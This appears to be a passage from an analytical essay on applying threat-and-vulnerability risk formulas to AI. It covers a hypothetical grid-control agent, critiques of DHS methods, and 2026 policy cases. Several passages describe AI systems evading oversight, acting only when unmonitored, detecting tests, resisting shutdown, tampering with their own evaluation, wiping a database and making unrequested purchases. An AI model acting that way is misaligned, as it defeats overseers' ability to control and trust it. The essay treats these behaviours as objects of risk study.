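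This remedy can be too slow, because a fault on a power line can spread within seconds, before an engineer has read the recommendation. The company could leave such emergencies to simple automatic breakers, which grids already use and which have no goals. But it would still lose any benefit from the agent rerouting power faster than people can.

On the normal-technology view, the company's main concern is hackers. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that prevents a catastrophic attack on the grid. The main limit seems to be whether attackers can organise and carry out such a large operation. AI that helped them coordinate might therefore add more risk than AI that found another flaw. An agent with access to all the switches could also make an attack easier, since hackers would need to take over one system instead of many substations.

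The remedies can conflict. A company worried about hackers might give its agent more access so that it can detect and block intruders quickly. If the agent is itself the danger, that access lets it do more harm. A second copy of the agent would help if the computer running the first broke down, but it would probably share any harmful goal.

Some precautions would help in most of these cases. Engineers who regularly practise running the grid by hand could restore power after an attack, a malfunction or an ordinary mistake, and hospitals with generators could keep operating in the meantime. On the accumulative hypothesis, it would also matter whether residents believed the company when it said that power would return by morning. None of this would help much against a superintelligent AI that could prevent people from taking back control. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control over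 advanced AI for decisive risks and monitoring across many sectors for accumulative ones.

### Whether a threat needs intent

Broad definitions of a threat, such as NIST's, include a faulty AI agent even if it has no intent. Narrower definitions require intent, so an agent without it is only a hazard, even if it causes a regional blackout.

The narrower definitions also differ in the intent they require. The usual security sense requires an intent to do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika require only an intent to exploit a vulnerability, which fits the concern about AI better. The paperclip maker harms people only because they are in its way. A grid agent might disable an alarm because the alarm interrupts its work, without intending anybody to lose power.

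The practical difference between a burglar and a storm is that the burglar looks for another way in when the owner locks the door. An AI system that repeatedly finds new ways round its restrictions to reach the same result is like the burglar in this respect, whether or not it experiences anything. A defender therefore does not have to settle the objection that a machine can't intend anything because it has no mind.

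This affects how an analyst estimates the danger, because past records are a better guide to accidents than to attacks. If the grid agent only makes mistakes, its first 10,000 hours of operation are a good guide to the next 10,000, as long as conditions stay the same. But the same record could be very misleading if the agent behaves well only while it benefits from doing so, or while engineers are watching.

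Calling AI a threat too readily can also mislead investigators. If they assume that an AI agent was scheming, they may overlook a broken sensor, or a manager who ignored three warnings about it. The word can draw attention away from the people who decided to give the agent so much access. It is therefore safer to call the agent a hazard until there is evidence that it adapts to get round people's controls.

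### What evidence would decide between the accounts

Some evidence of this kind comes from controlled experiments in which researchers gave AI models broad goals and an opportunity to act against instructions. Some models interfered with the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted being shut down. According to the Federation of American Scientists, critics reply that many of these experiments use artificial situations and tell the model to pursue a goal, which may encourage the behaviour. The results show that models can act like this under certain conditions, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

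Incidents outside the laboratory are also hard to interpret. Besides the agent that wiped a database, Stix and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Neither case shows whether the agent misunderstood its task or was pursuing some other goal, and a single wrong action fits the normal-technology view and the autonomous view equally well.

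The autonomous view would gain much more support if systems in everyday use, without being prompted to misbehave, pursued the same unwanted result in many different situations and found new routes to it when people blocked the old ones. It would lose support if AI systems became much more capable and gained much more access over several years, yet investigators could still trace nearly all serious harm to malicious users or random errors. Good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers would learn more from its behaviour in situations where there was no sign of monitoring.

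The most useful figure for testing the claim that a catalyst is nearly certain would be the number of serious near misses per system per year. If this rate fell faster than the number of powerful systems grew, the total danger would be shrinking. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, shocks of similar size should do more damage over time, and recovery should take longer. Investigators could check this against records of blackouts, bank failures and cyberattacks, though they would have to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes.

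The decisive hypothesis is the hardest to test, because a long period without serious incidents is what people would see if there were no danger, but might also be what they would see if a capable system were waiting for a better opportunity. The Federation of American Scientists therefore advises policymakers to ask whether the evidence they want is likely to arrive in time for them to act on it. For the grid agent, it probably would if the company started with one small town where the worst likely outcome was a few hours without power. The same kind of trial isn't possible for a system whose first serious failure might be permanent.

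## Whether threat and vulnerability can be estimated separately and multiplied

An electricity company that tries out an AI agent in one small town can measure how often the agent attempts something harmful and how often the engineers fail to stop it. Multiplying the two figures gives the rate of harmful actions that get through only if the second figure reflects how the engineers perform when the agent attempts something harmful. An average over the whole trial may not reflect that.

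### Attacks that coincide with weakness

Suppose attackers do one unit of damage if they arrive at a site while its gate is unguarded, and none otherwise. On a given day, the threat is 1 if attackers come and 0 if they don't, and the vulnerability is 1 if the gate is unguarded and 0 if it isn't.

At the first site, attackers come on half of all days and the gate is unguarded on half of all days, independently of each other. They coincide on a quarter of days, so the true risk is 0.25 a day, which is also the product of the averages. At the second site, attackers come on only 40% of days, but the gate is unguarded on exactly those days, perhaps because a guard is selling the attackers his timetable. The true risk is 0.4 a day, but multiplying the averages gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An analyst who multiplied them would therefore protect the first site, although the second is in more danger.

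The error is the covariance of the two factors, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

E(T × V) = E(T) × E(V) + Cov(T, V)

The covariance is 0.24 at the second site, but it can also be negative. If the gate at the first site were unguarded only on days when the attackers stayed home, the true risk would be zero, but the product would still be 0.25.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, makes the general objection that the TVC formula ignores correlations among its factors. These correlations are statistical and differ from site to site, whereas Cardona made hazard and vulnerability depend on each other by definition.

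The objection doesn't apply to RAND's version of the formula, because RAND defined vulnerability as the chance of damage given an attack. At the second site that chance is 1, so the risk is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. But that chance is hard to estimate. An inspector who visits on random days will find the gate unguarded 40% of the time and report 0.4. To report 1, the inspector would have to know when the attackers come, which is what the threat analyst is supposed to work out. The two factors can therefore be multiplied, but the inspector and the analyst can't safely estimate them without talking to each other.

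Cox has other objections to the formula. Risks calculated one site at a time can't simply be added together. If either of two power lines can supply a town, losing one does no damage, so an analyst who scores each line alone finds no risk at either, but an attack on both would black out the town. Officials also can't use the scores to work out how to divide a budget for the greatest reduction in risk. The numbers are subjective and ambiguous too, especially when experts assign a probability directly to the actions of an intelligent enemy. Cox would rather model how such an enemy pursues its goals, using a two-level optimisation in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least harm.

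Some of the ambiguity is in the words "given that it occurs". Cox and Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, give the example of an attacker who can see each day how likely an attack is to succeed, and waits until the odds are good enough. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. An attacker who acts as soon as the chance is at least 20% will succeed 60% of the time and will seldom wait more than a day or two. One who holds out for 90% will wait about ten days and succeed 95% of the time. An engineer who averaged over all days would put the same site's vulnerability at 50%. All three figures are correct answers to different questions, and an analyst can't choose among them without knowing how patient the attacker is.

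### An attacker who does research

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) includes patience as one of several examples. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors. They trace the sequences of failures that could end in an accident and estimate how likely each one is. Brown and Cox object to using this method for terrorism because terrorists, unlike reactors, gather information before they act.

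An attacker might even read the assessment. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The third attack then becomes the likely one, and the top two have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might simply attempt whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. The ranking would then come true because the attacker followed it, as any other ranking would have.

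Secrecy would prevent both of these problems, but not the one in Brown and Cox's main example. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 0.3 chance of success, or plan B, which has a 0.6 chance, but not both. Both sides know these figures. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can either protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000. The attacker only wants to succeed, so it chooses the plan with the better odds.

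A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends defending against B alone. But the attacker might be able to find out beforehand whether B would work. If so, there is a 0.6 chance that B would work and the attacker goes ahead with it. In the remaining 0.4 of cases, the attacker tries A instead, which has a 0.3 chance of success.

- Defending B alone saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
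- Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 lives from plan B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 from plan A, which makes 576,000.

The experts' figures of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct given what both sides knew at the start, but the attacker later learned more. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans, prefers A if both would work, and gives up if neither would. Calculating the expected deaths in each case shows how much they depend on the attacker's information.

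| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Deaths with no defence | Deaths if B alone is defended | Deaths if the defence is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In Brown and Cox's last case, the chance of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but every attack that goes ahead now succeeds. By their own figures, the expected deaths are therefore higher than when the attacker knew nothing. Yet they describe this case as the one with the lowest risk to the defender, because the attacker sometimes gives up. A defender who looked only at the chance of an attack would think that the risk had fallen.

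Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for defenders who don't know what the attacker can find out. The defender lists the probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In this example, the defender would split the defence, because the worst case is then 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for defending B. But if the attacker can learn nothing, splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths than defending B.

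Somebody willing to estimate the probability that the attacker can research B might therefore choose differently. If the only possibilities are the first two rows of the table, splitting the defence is better only when that probability is above 62.5%. However, the example also assumes that the attacker doesn't care how many people die. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and who could see the defences, would respond to a heavily defended B by attacking A, with 300,000 expected deaths even without any research. Splitting the defence would limit expected deaths to 120,000.

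### Records that hide who attacked

Brown and Cox use invented data to show that good records of past attacks can mislead a defender that relies on them instead of guessing. In their example, the defender has seen 1,100 attacks of type A, of which 505 succeeded, and 1,011 of type B, of which 110 succeeded. The success rate is 46% for type A and 11% for type B, so the defender strengthens its protection against type A.

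The attackers know something that the records leave out, which is that some of them are much better trained than others.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. It looks harder in the totals only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. (Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.) If the new defences drove everyone to type B and the success rates stayed the same, about 49% of attacks would succeed, up from 29%.

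That last condition is a big assumption, because the 91% comes from only 11 attacks, and the elite attackers may have chosen type B on the few occasions when it was unusually easy. They might do much worse over a thousand more attempts. But the example still shows that an accurate measure of past vulnerability can fail to predict how well a defence will work, because the measure depends on both the quality of the target and the skill of the people who happened to attack it.

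### Ezell's defence and the rejoinder

Brown and Cox were answering Barry Ezell and four colleagues, who had defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Ezell's group called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, storms or engineered systems.

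Two of the group replied in a one-page *Letter to the Editor* (Ezell and Collins, 2011). They complained that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations the 2010 article already admitted. They also wrote that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack, and that nobody had shown that methods illustrated with toy examples would work on real terrorism problems.

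The rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), argues that analysts can't use knowledge they don't have, and that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim. The second point is logically correct but settles less than Brown and Cox suggest, because a counterexample shows that the formula can mislead without showing how often it does. A defender with a deadline may care more about how often.

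The principle that Ezell's group defended also holds in the example of plans A and B. An analyst who thought there was an even chance that the attacker could research B could include that probability in the calculation and still multiply. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information, for instance with a game tree, a diagram of each side's possible moves. But they reject the usual practice of asking experts for only one probability per attack.

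Brown and Cox go further and say that expert forecasts of what nations, fighters and leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses, citing Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political judgement. Ezell and Collins called this unproved, and pointed to a US military programme for predicting crises whose target was 80% accuracy. According to an evaluation that Brown and Cox quoted in reply, simple models could come close to the target by predicting that whatever happened last period would happen again, but these models missed the start and end of every conflict. Security officials mostly want warning of those changes. Still, the forecasts Tetlock studied were about political events in general, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an engineer and an intelligence officer together could rank ten power stations.

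### The National Research Council's verdict

Congress had already asked for an outside review of DHS's methods, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The council, which advises the US government on science, approved of treating risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, because this helps analysts organise what they know. But it judged the product of the three "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. The review cites Cox's papers on the formula, so it is not wholly independent confirmation of them.

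The council distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse, dependence and feedback. When the factors depend on each other, an analyst can in principle use conditional probabilities, which can still be multiplied, as at the site with the corrupt guard. Feedback occurs when a choice that changes one factor goes on to change the others. The council thinks no simple product can represent feedback, and it recommends game theory, models of attackers and defenders, or methods that revise the probability of an attack as new observations come in.

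For natural hazards the council reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and judged DHS's models for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes close to the state of the art. In a flood analysis, the threat is the yearly probability of each volume of river flow. Vulnerability covers how high the water rises at that flow and whether the levee holds. Consequence is the damage behind the levee. Hydrologists can estimate the threat from river records while soil engineers study the levee separately, because the levee's weaknesses don't affect how likely each flow is. Analysts can compare their predictions with real floods.

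Even so, the estimates are rough. The council notes that a mature risk assessment is often uncertain by a factor of three to ten, or more. In New Orleans, Hurricane Katrina overtopped some levees, but others collapsed at water levels they were supposed to withstand, because the soil beneath them was weaker than engineers had thought. Levees also encourage people to settle behind them, but that feedback takes years, and planners can watch it happen.

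In practice, DHS often didn't use all three factors. FEMA set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant when it allocated grants, partly because it had neither the staff nor the time to assess them all. It usually gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%, and population dominated the consequences, so the formula came close to measuring population alone.

Where officials did measure vulnerability, the numbers could be hard to interpret. DHS rated the fences, gates, guards and management of important sites and averaged the ratings into a regional index. In a made-up example for central Chicago, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, and officials described this as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The council asked whether this meant a fall in expected yearly loss, in expected casualties or only in a position on a scale. If the ratings were accurate only to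 within 20%, the true order of the two scores could be reversed. Multiplying such an index by a threat and a consequence would give a number with no clear meaning, even if the threat and consequence had been estimated carefully.

The National Research Council judged that only the Department of Homeland Security's methods for analysing the risk of natural disasters were adequate for supporting decisions. Its other methods were not yet adequate, because the council found no evidence that anyone had tested their validity and reliability. The council also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters into a single measure of risk.

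### AI systems that respond to defences

Whether these criticisms apply to AI depends on how an AI system comes to do harm. Suppose engineers review everything the grid agent proposes to do. On an ordinary day they miss 1% of harmful actions. On one day in 20 they are short-staffed and miss half. Their average miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345, or about 3.5%. If the agent's harmful proposals are mistakes that fall on random days, the company can multiply their frequency by 3.5% to estimate correctly how often harmful actions get past review.

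Now suppose that the mistakes come mostly during winter storms, which give the agent unfamiliar readings and also keep engineers busy elsewhere. The relevant miss rate could be close to 50%, more than 14 times the average, even though nobody intends harm. The company can correct its estimate by measuring the miss rate during storms. But if the agent has learned to make its harmful proposals when nobody will look at them closely, a better measurement won't help for long. Once the company hires more staff for stormy days, the agent may use public holidays instead. The council calls the first case dependence and the second feedback, and the difference matters more to the estimate than whether anyone calls the agent a threat.

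*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, 2025) raises a similar worry. Engineers can analyse a power station by diagramming its components, finding how often each one fails and combining the figures. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can change whenever the developer retrains it, and it may fail in ways that nobody had put in the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

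AI developers have an advantage over people who study terrorists. They can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, and vary the information it has to see how its choices change. If the model behaves the same way in real use, they have something close to the attacker's decision rule, which Brown and Cox said the formula lacked. The advantage shrinks if the model can tell a test from real use. It would then have information about its own future behaviour that the developers lacked, and reassuring test results would be no better a guide than the defender's records of attacks A and B.

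Human misuse falls somewhere between the two. A criminal who uses AI to write malicious software will adapt to defences, as criminals did before AI. The model itself need not adapt, so the analyst has to predict how people will respond.

### A separate model for each pathway

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that no single equation fits every way AI could cause a catastrophe. They describe four pathways, each as a function of its own list of factors.

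| Pathway | Factors |
|---|---|
| An AI system pursues the wrong goals on its own | Capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment, weakness of safeguards |
| People use AI to do harm | Capability, access, severity of the misuse, weakness of safeguards |
| An organisation runs AI carelessly | Capability, access, organisational vulnerability, weakness of safeguards |
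| Competitors deploy AI too quickly | Capability, access, competitive pressure, weakness of safeguards |

They reject multiplying all the factors together because the product is zero whenever any factor is zero. A zero result is reasonable only if the harm can't happen without that factor. A system might do lasting damage with a single action and then stop, so its persistence could be zero. A model with no access to outside tools could still do harm through the people who act on its advice. Multiplying by persistence in the first case, or by tool access in the second, would give a risk of zero.

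This argument is weaker against the simpler product of threat and vulnerability. Under the concurrence claim, any one route to harm requires both, so a zero for either rules that route out. A product can wrongly rule out harm when analysts add factors that are common but not essential, or apply one list of factors to every route.

The separate functions are safer than a single product but less useful for making decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the shape of the functions or calibrate them against data. The pathways also overlap, for instance when competition leads a company to weaken its safeguards, so nobody can simply add the four results. A regulator could use the lists to check whether an assessment had left something out, but not to decide which pathway should get more money.

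Multiplication does work in one case. The probability of an existential outcome that involves a catastrophe equals the probability of the catastrophe times the probability that it leads to such an outcome. The two events don't have to be independent, because the second probability is conditional on the first event. The total probability of an existential outcome also includes the probability of reaching one without a catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment.

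Even here, looking at one factor alone can mislead. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and one catastrophe in ten is unrecoverable, so the existential risk is 1%. A new safeguard prevents two-thirds of the recoverable catastrophes and a fifth of the unrecoverable ones. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 3.8% and the existential risk to 0.8%. But the share of catastrophes that are unrecoverable rises from 10% to about 21%, so someone who tracked only that share would think the safeguard had made society more fragile.

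### Estimates in orders of magnitude

Wisakanto and colleagues think that assessors should produce numbers even though AI is hard to model. In their method, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in rough bands, such as factors of ten, and give the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They record these in a workbook, which combines them into a report card for the system.

To find hazards, the assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and means of acting, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine the highest level that seems plausible for that system while holding everything else constant. For example, they might ask what a system could do if it became as good as possible at planning while its knowledge of biology stayed the same. They also consider harm from failing at a task separately from harm from succeeding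 at one. Success can cause harm when a system is skilled enough to carry out a plan but can't judge side effects well enough to see that the plan is dangerous.

The method favours breadth over detail because Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible when assessors might otherwise study a few familiar dangers closely and miss others. Writing down the assumptions also lets other people find weak ones, which the National Research Council often couldn't do at DHS.

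Multiplying the bands, however, quickly widens them. Suppose assessors believe that criminals will use a model for between one and ten serious attacks a year, and that between 0.1% and 1% of these will cause a disaster. The expected number of disasters is then between 0.001 and 0.1 a year, or between one in a thousand years and one in ten. If even the low end is unacceptable, this range may be enough to decide that a model needs stronger safeguards, but it is little help in choosing between two safeguards that would each halve the risk.

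Wide bands also don't help if the assessor has estimated the wrong quantity. The grid engineers' average miss rate was 3.5%, and a band from 1% to 10% would seem wide enough. But if the agent acts only when the engineers are short-staffed, the right figure is 50%, which is outside the band. Changing one factor while holding the others constant can lead to the same mistake, because an adaptive system or a clever criminal will change the others too. Wisakanto and colleagues add a step in which assessors look for interactions between factors, but it works only if they think of the right ones.

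### Whether tests of AI measure vulnerability

Most of the evidence assessors can use to choose these bands comes from tests of AI models, and it mainly concerns what the models can do. These tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red teaming, in which a group tries to make a model misbehave. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that both give only a lower bound on capability. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. The results can therefore show that a danger exists, but not that it is small.

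Some studies measure what people can do with a model's help, which is closer to what a threat analyst needs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no statistically significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is valuable because a model that answers written questions well may still be little help with practical problems, such as cell cultures that keep dying. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect.

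The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and later ones are much stronger. By September 2026, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated the model as having reached the lower of Anthropic's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for weapons that already exist. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the same help.

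Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much AI adds to an attacker's ability to grow a virus. The risk of an outbreak also depends on whether suppliers check who is ordering dangerous material, how soon doctors notice an unusual illness, and how quickly a health service can respond. The same gain in ability could lead to a contained incident in one country and an epidemic in another.

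According to Wisakanto and colleagues, current methods often miss weaknesses that appear only when somebody examines the whole social setting in which an AI system operates. A company can test its own model every week, but a society's vulnerability is harder to test because no one is responsible for it and an epidemic can't be repeated in a laboratory. Red teams look mostly for weaknesses in the model's own safeguards. In Khlaaf's terms, this tests the security of the model, which is only one of the barriers between an attacker and the public.

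An assessment that measures only capability treats vulnerability as a constant, much as FEMA did when it set vulnerability to 1.0 for everyone. This is defensible over short periods if AI is improving faster than society's defences change, but it fails once defences differ or start to respond. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so its effect depends on how quickly the software's owners can repair them. Counting the flaws a model finds in a test doesn't measure how long a hospital takes to install a repair.

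Capability and vulnerability are also harder to separate than they appear from capability tests. FAIR defines vulnerability partly by the attacker's skill, so these tests would be evidence about both threat and vulnerability, but only if the analyst also knew how strong the defences were.

Infrastructure planners can study vulnerability without estimating the threat. They take a model of a whole network, remove a component, and calculate how well the rest works, whatever caused the loss. Brown and Cox prefer this approach because an attack on an electrical substation matters if it leads to something like the 2003 blackout in north-eastern America. The National Research Council reports that students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown teaches, had completed more than 100 such studies of power, water, transport and internet networks, using only public data and ordinary office software.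 These studies partly address Ezell and Collins's doubt about whether the methods would scale.

The same calculation could show which grid failures a region would survive, whether an AI agent, a hacker or a storm caused them. It requires knowing what flows through the network and where it can go instead, which engineers know for electricity. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to consider a society's shared ability to tell what is true, but nobody has mapped that in comparable detail.

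## Whether to reduce the threat or the vulnerability

Engineers who remove a substation from a model of the grid can see where the network needs strengthening without knowing who might attack it. A government worried about AI could likewise spend money on making hospitals, power lines and software able to withstand an attack. Or it could try to restrict what AI models can do, who can use them or how fast they improve. Under the concurrence claim, either policy would be enough if it worked perfectly. Since neither will, governments have to decide how far to rely on each.

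### Limits on AI

When the Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it tried to limit the model's ability to break into software. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Its ability to break into software had improved steadily as training went on. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

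Moonshot then gave the same test to the released model and to a version trained without the cuts. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per flaw. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

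They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which might slow an unskilled attacker. But attackers can choose among models, and V4.1-Flash, an open model from rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test. The threat would fall noticeably only if most developers of comparable open models made similar cuts, and probably deeper ones.

Moonshot stated the more modest aim of not releasing an open model that would extend what the strongest AI can do in cyberattacks. It says that closed models released at least three months before K3.1 Pro are still ahead of it. It adds that open models also help defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review.

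Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

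The speed limit is the most concrete of these proposals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He considers a case in which AI goes through six more generations once it starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

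Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that even this would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate one. Lifland and Amodei both want to slow AI down to gain time for safety work, but they disagree about how much time it needs.

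### Adaptation and the time it takes

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that limits on AI become less feasible as more developers learn to build advanced models, and that such limits block useful applications as well as harmful ones. They proposed supplementing these limits with societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They sorted adaptive measures by where each interrupts the path to harm.

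- Measures to avoid harm make a harmful use of AI less likely. The police might arrest gangs that use AI to write convincing emails to hospital staff.
- Measures to defend against harm stop such a use from succeeding. The hospital might install a better mail filter.
- Measures to remedy harm limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. The hospital might keep its backups on a separate network.

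Adaptation is broader than reducing vulnerability. An arrest reduces the threat without changing the AI, and separate backups mainly reduce the consequence.

A new AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models at a few companies, and spreads as it becomes cheaper to reproduce. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that governments should spend this time on defences, because stopping the spread altogether would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell.

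In cybersecurity, defenders may have about half a year before open models match an advance in the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had put the performance gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the gap keeps shrinking, defenders will have less time after each advance.

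The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the buffer. Defenders may have longer if a company tests a model privately for some months before release and warns them what it can do. They may have less time if the attacker is a government with its own strong model, or a criminal who has bypassed a closed model's safeguards.

Whether half a year is enough depends on the repair. A hospital could move its backups in that time, but it might need years to replace scanners whose maker no longer updates their software. In June 2026, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies called for swift action in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (US National Security Agency, 2026). They expected frontier AI to transform attack and defence, and wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months."

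### A flaw that nobody relied on

Cryptography gave both policies a practical test in 2026. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or published a program. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break many older schemes, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. This took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Each extra bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

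HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The flaw was real and somebody knew how to exploit it, but nobody had deployed HAWK, so no messages or programs depended on it. Without that exposure, the vulnerability posed no risk to users. The remedy was also fairly easy, since the designers lost years of work but nobody had to replace any computers.

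The HAWK case supports reducing vulnerability early, and it is evidence against some limits on AI capabilities. Moonshot tried to remove its model's skill at attacking software. If Anthropic had removed Claude's skill at attacking cryptography, the flaw might still have been in HAWK when governments and companies began to use it.

### A flaw already in use

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered that part of the internet's cryptography is weaker than experts had believed. The weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed", so nobody's messages had become easier to decipher in principle. The discovery changed the threat, because AI could now find what human experts had missed. In Shirey's terms, the weaknesses had been dangling, as far as anyone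 knew, and a matching threat was now much closer. A FAIR analyst would say instead that vulnerability had risen, because an attacker with such a model would be more likely to succeed.

The companies acted on both factors. To limit the threat, they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography. To reduce the vulnerability, they are moving their own systems to post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They had planned to finish this move several years from now, but have brought the target forward to the first half of 2027.

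They had told the US government first, and it issued its own warning on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster transition.

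Anthropic and OpenAI plan to repair their systems in about the time it takes open models to catch up with today's closed ones. Most organisations will take much longer. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems, depending on what the cryptography is used for, and until 2035 to protect the rest.

An example with invented figures shows how secrecy and repair work together. Suppose hostile researchers have a 5% chance each month of finding one of the weaknesses for themselves, and withholding the methods halves this to 2.5%. The table gives the chance that they find the weakness before an organisation replaces its cryptography.

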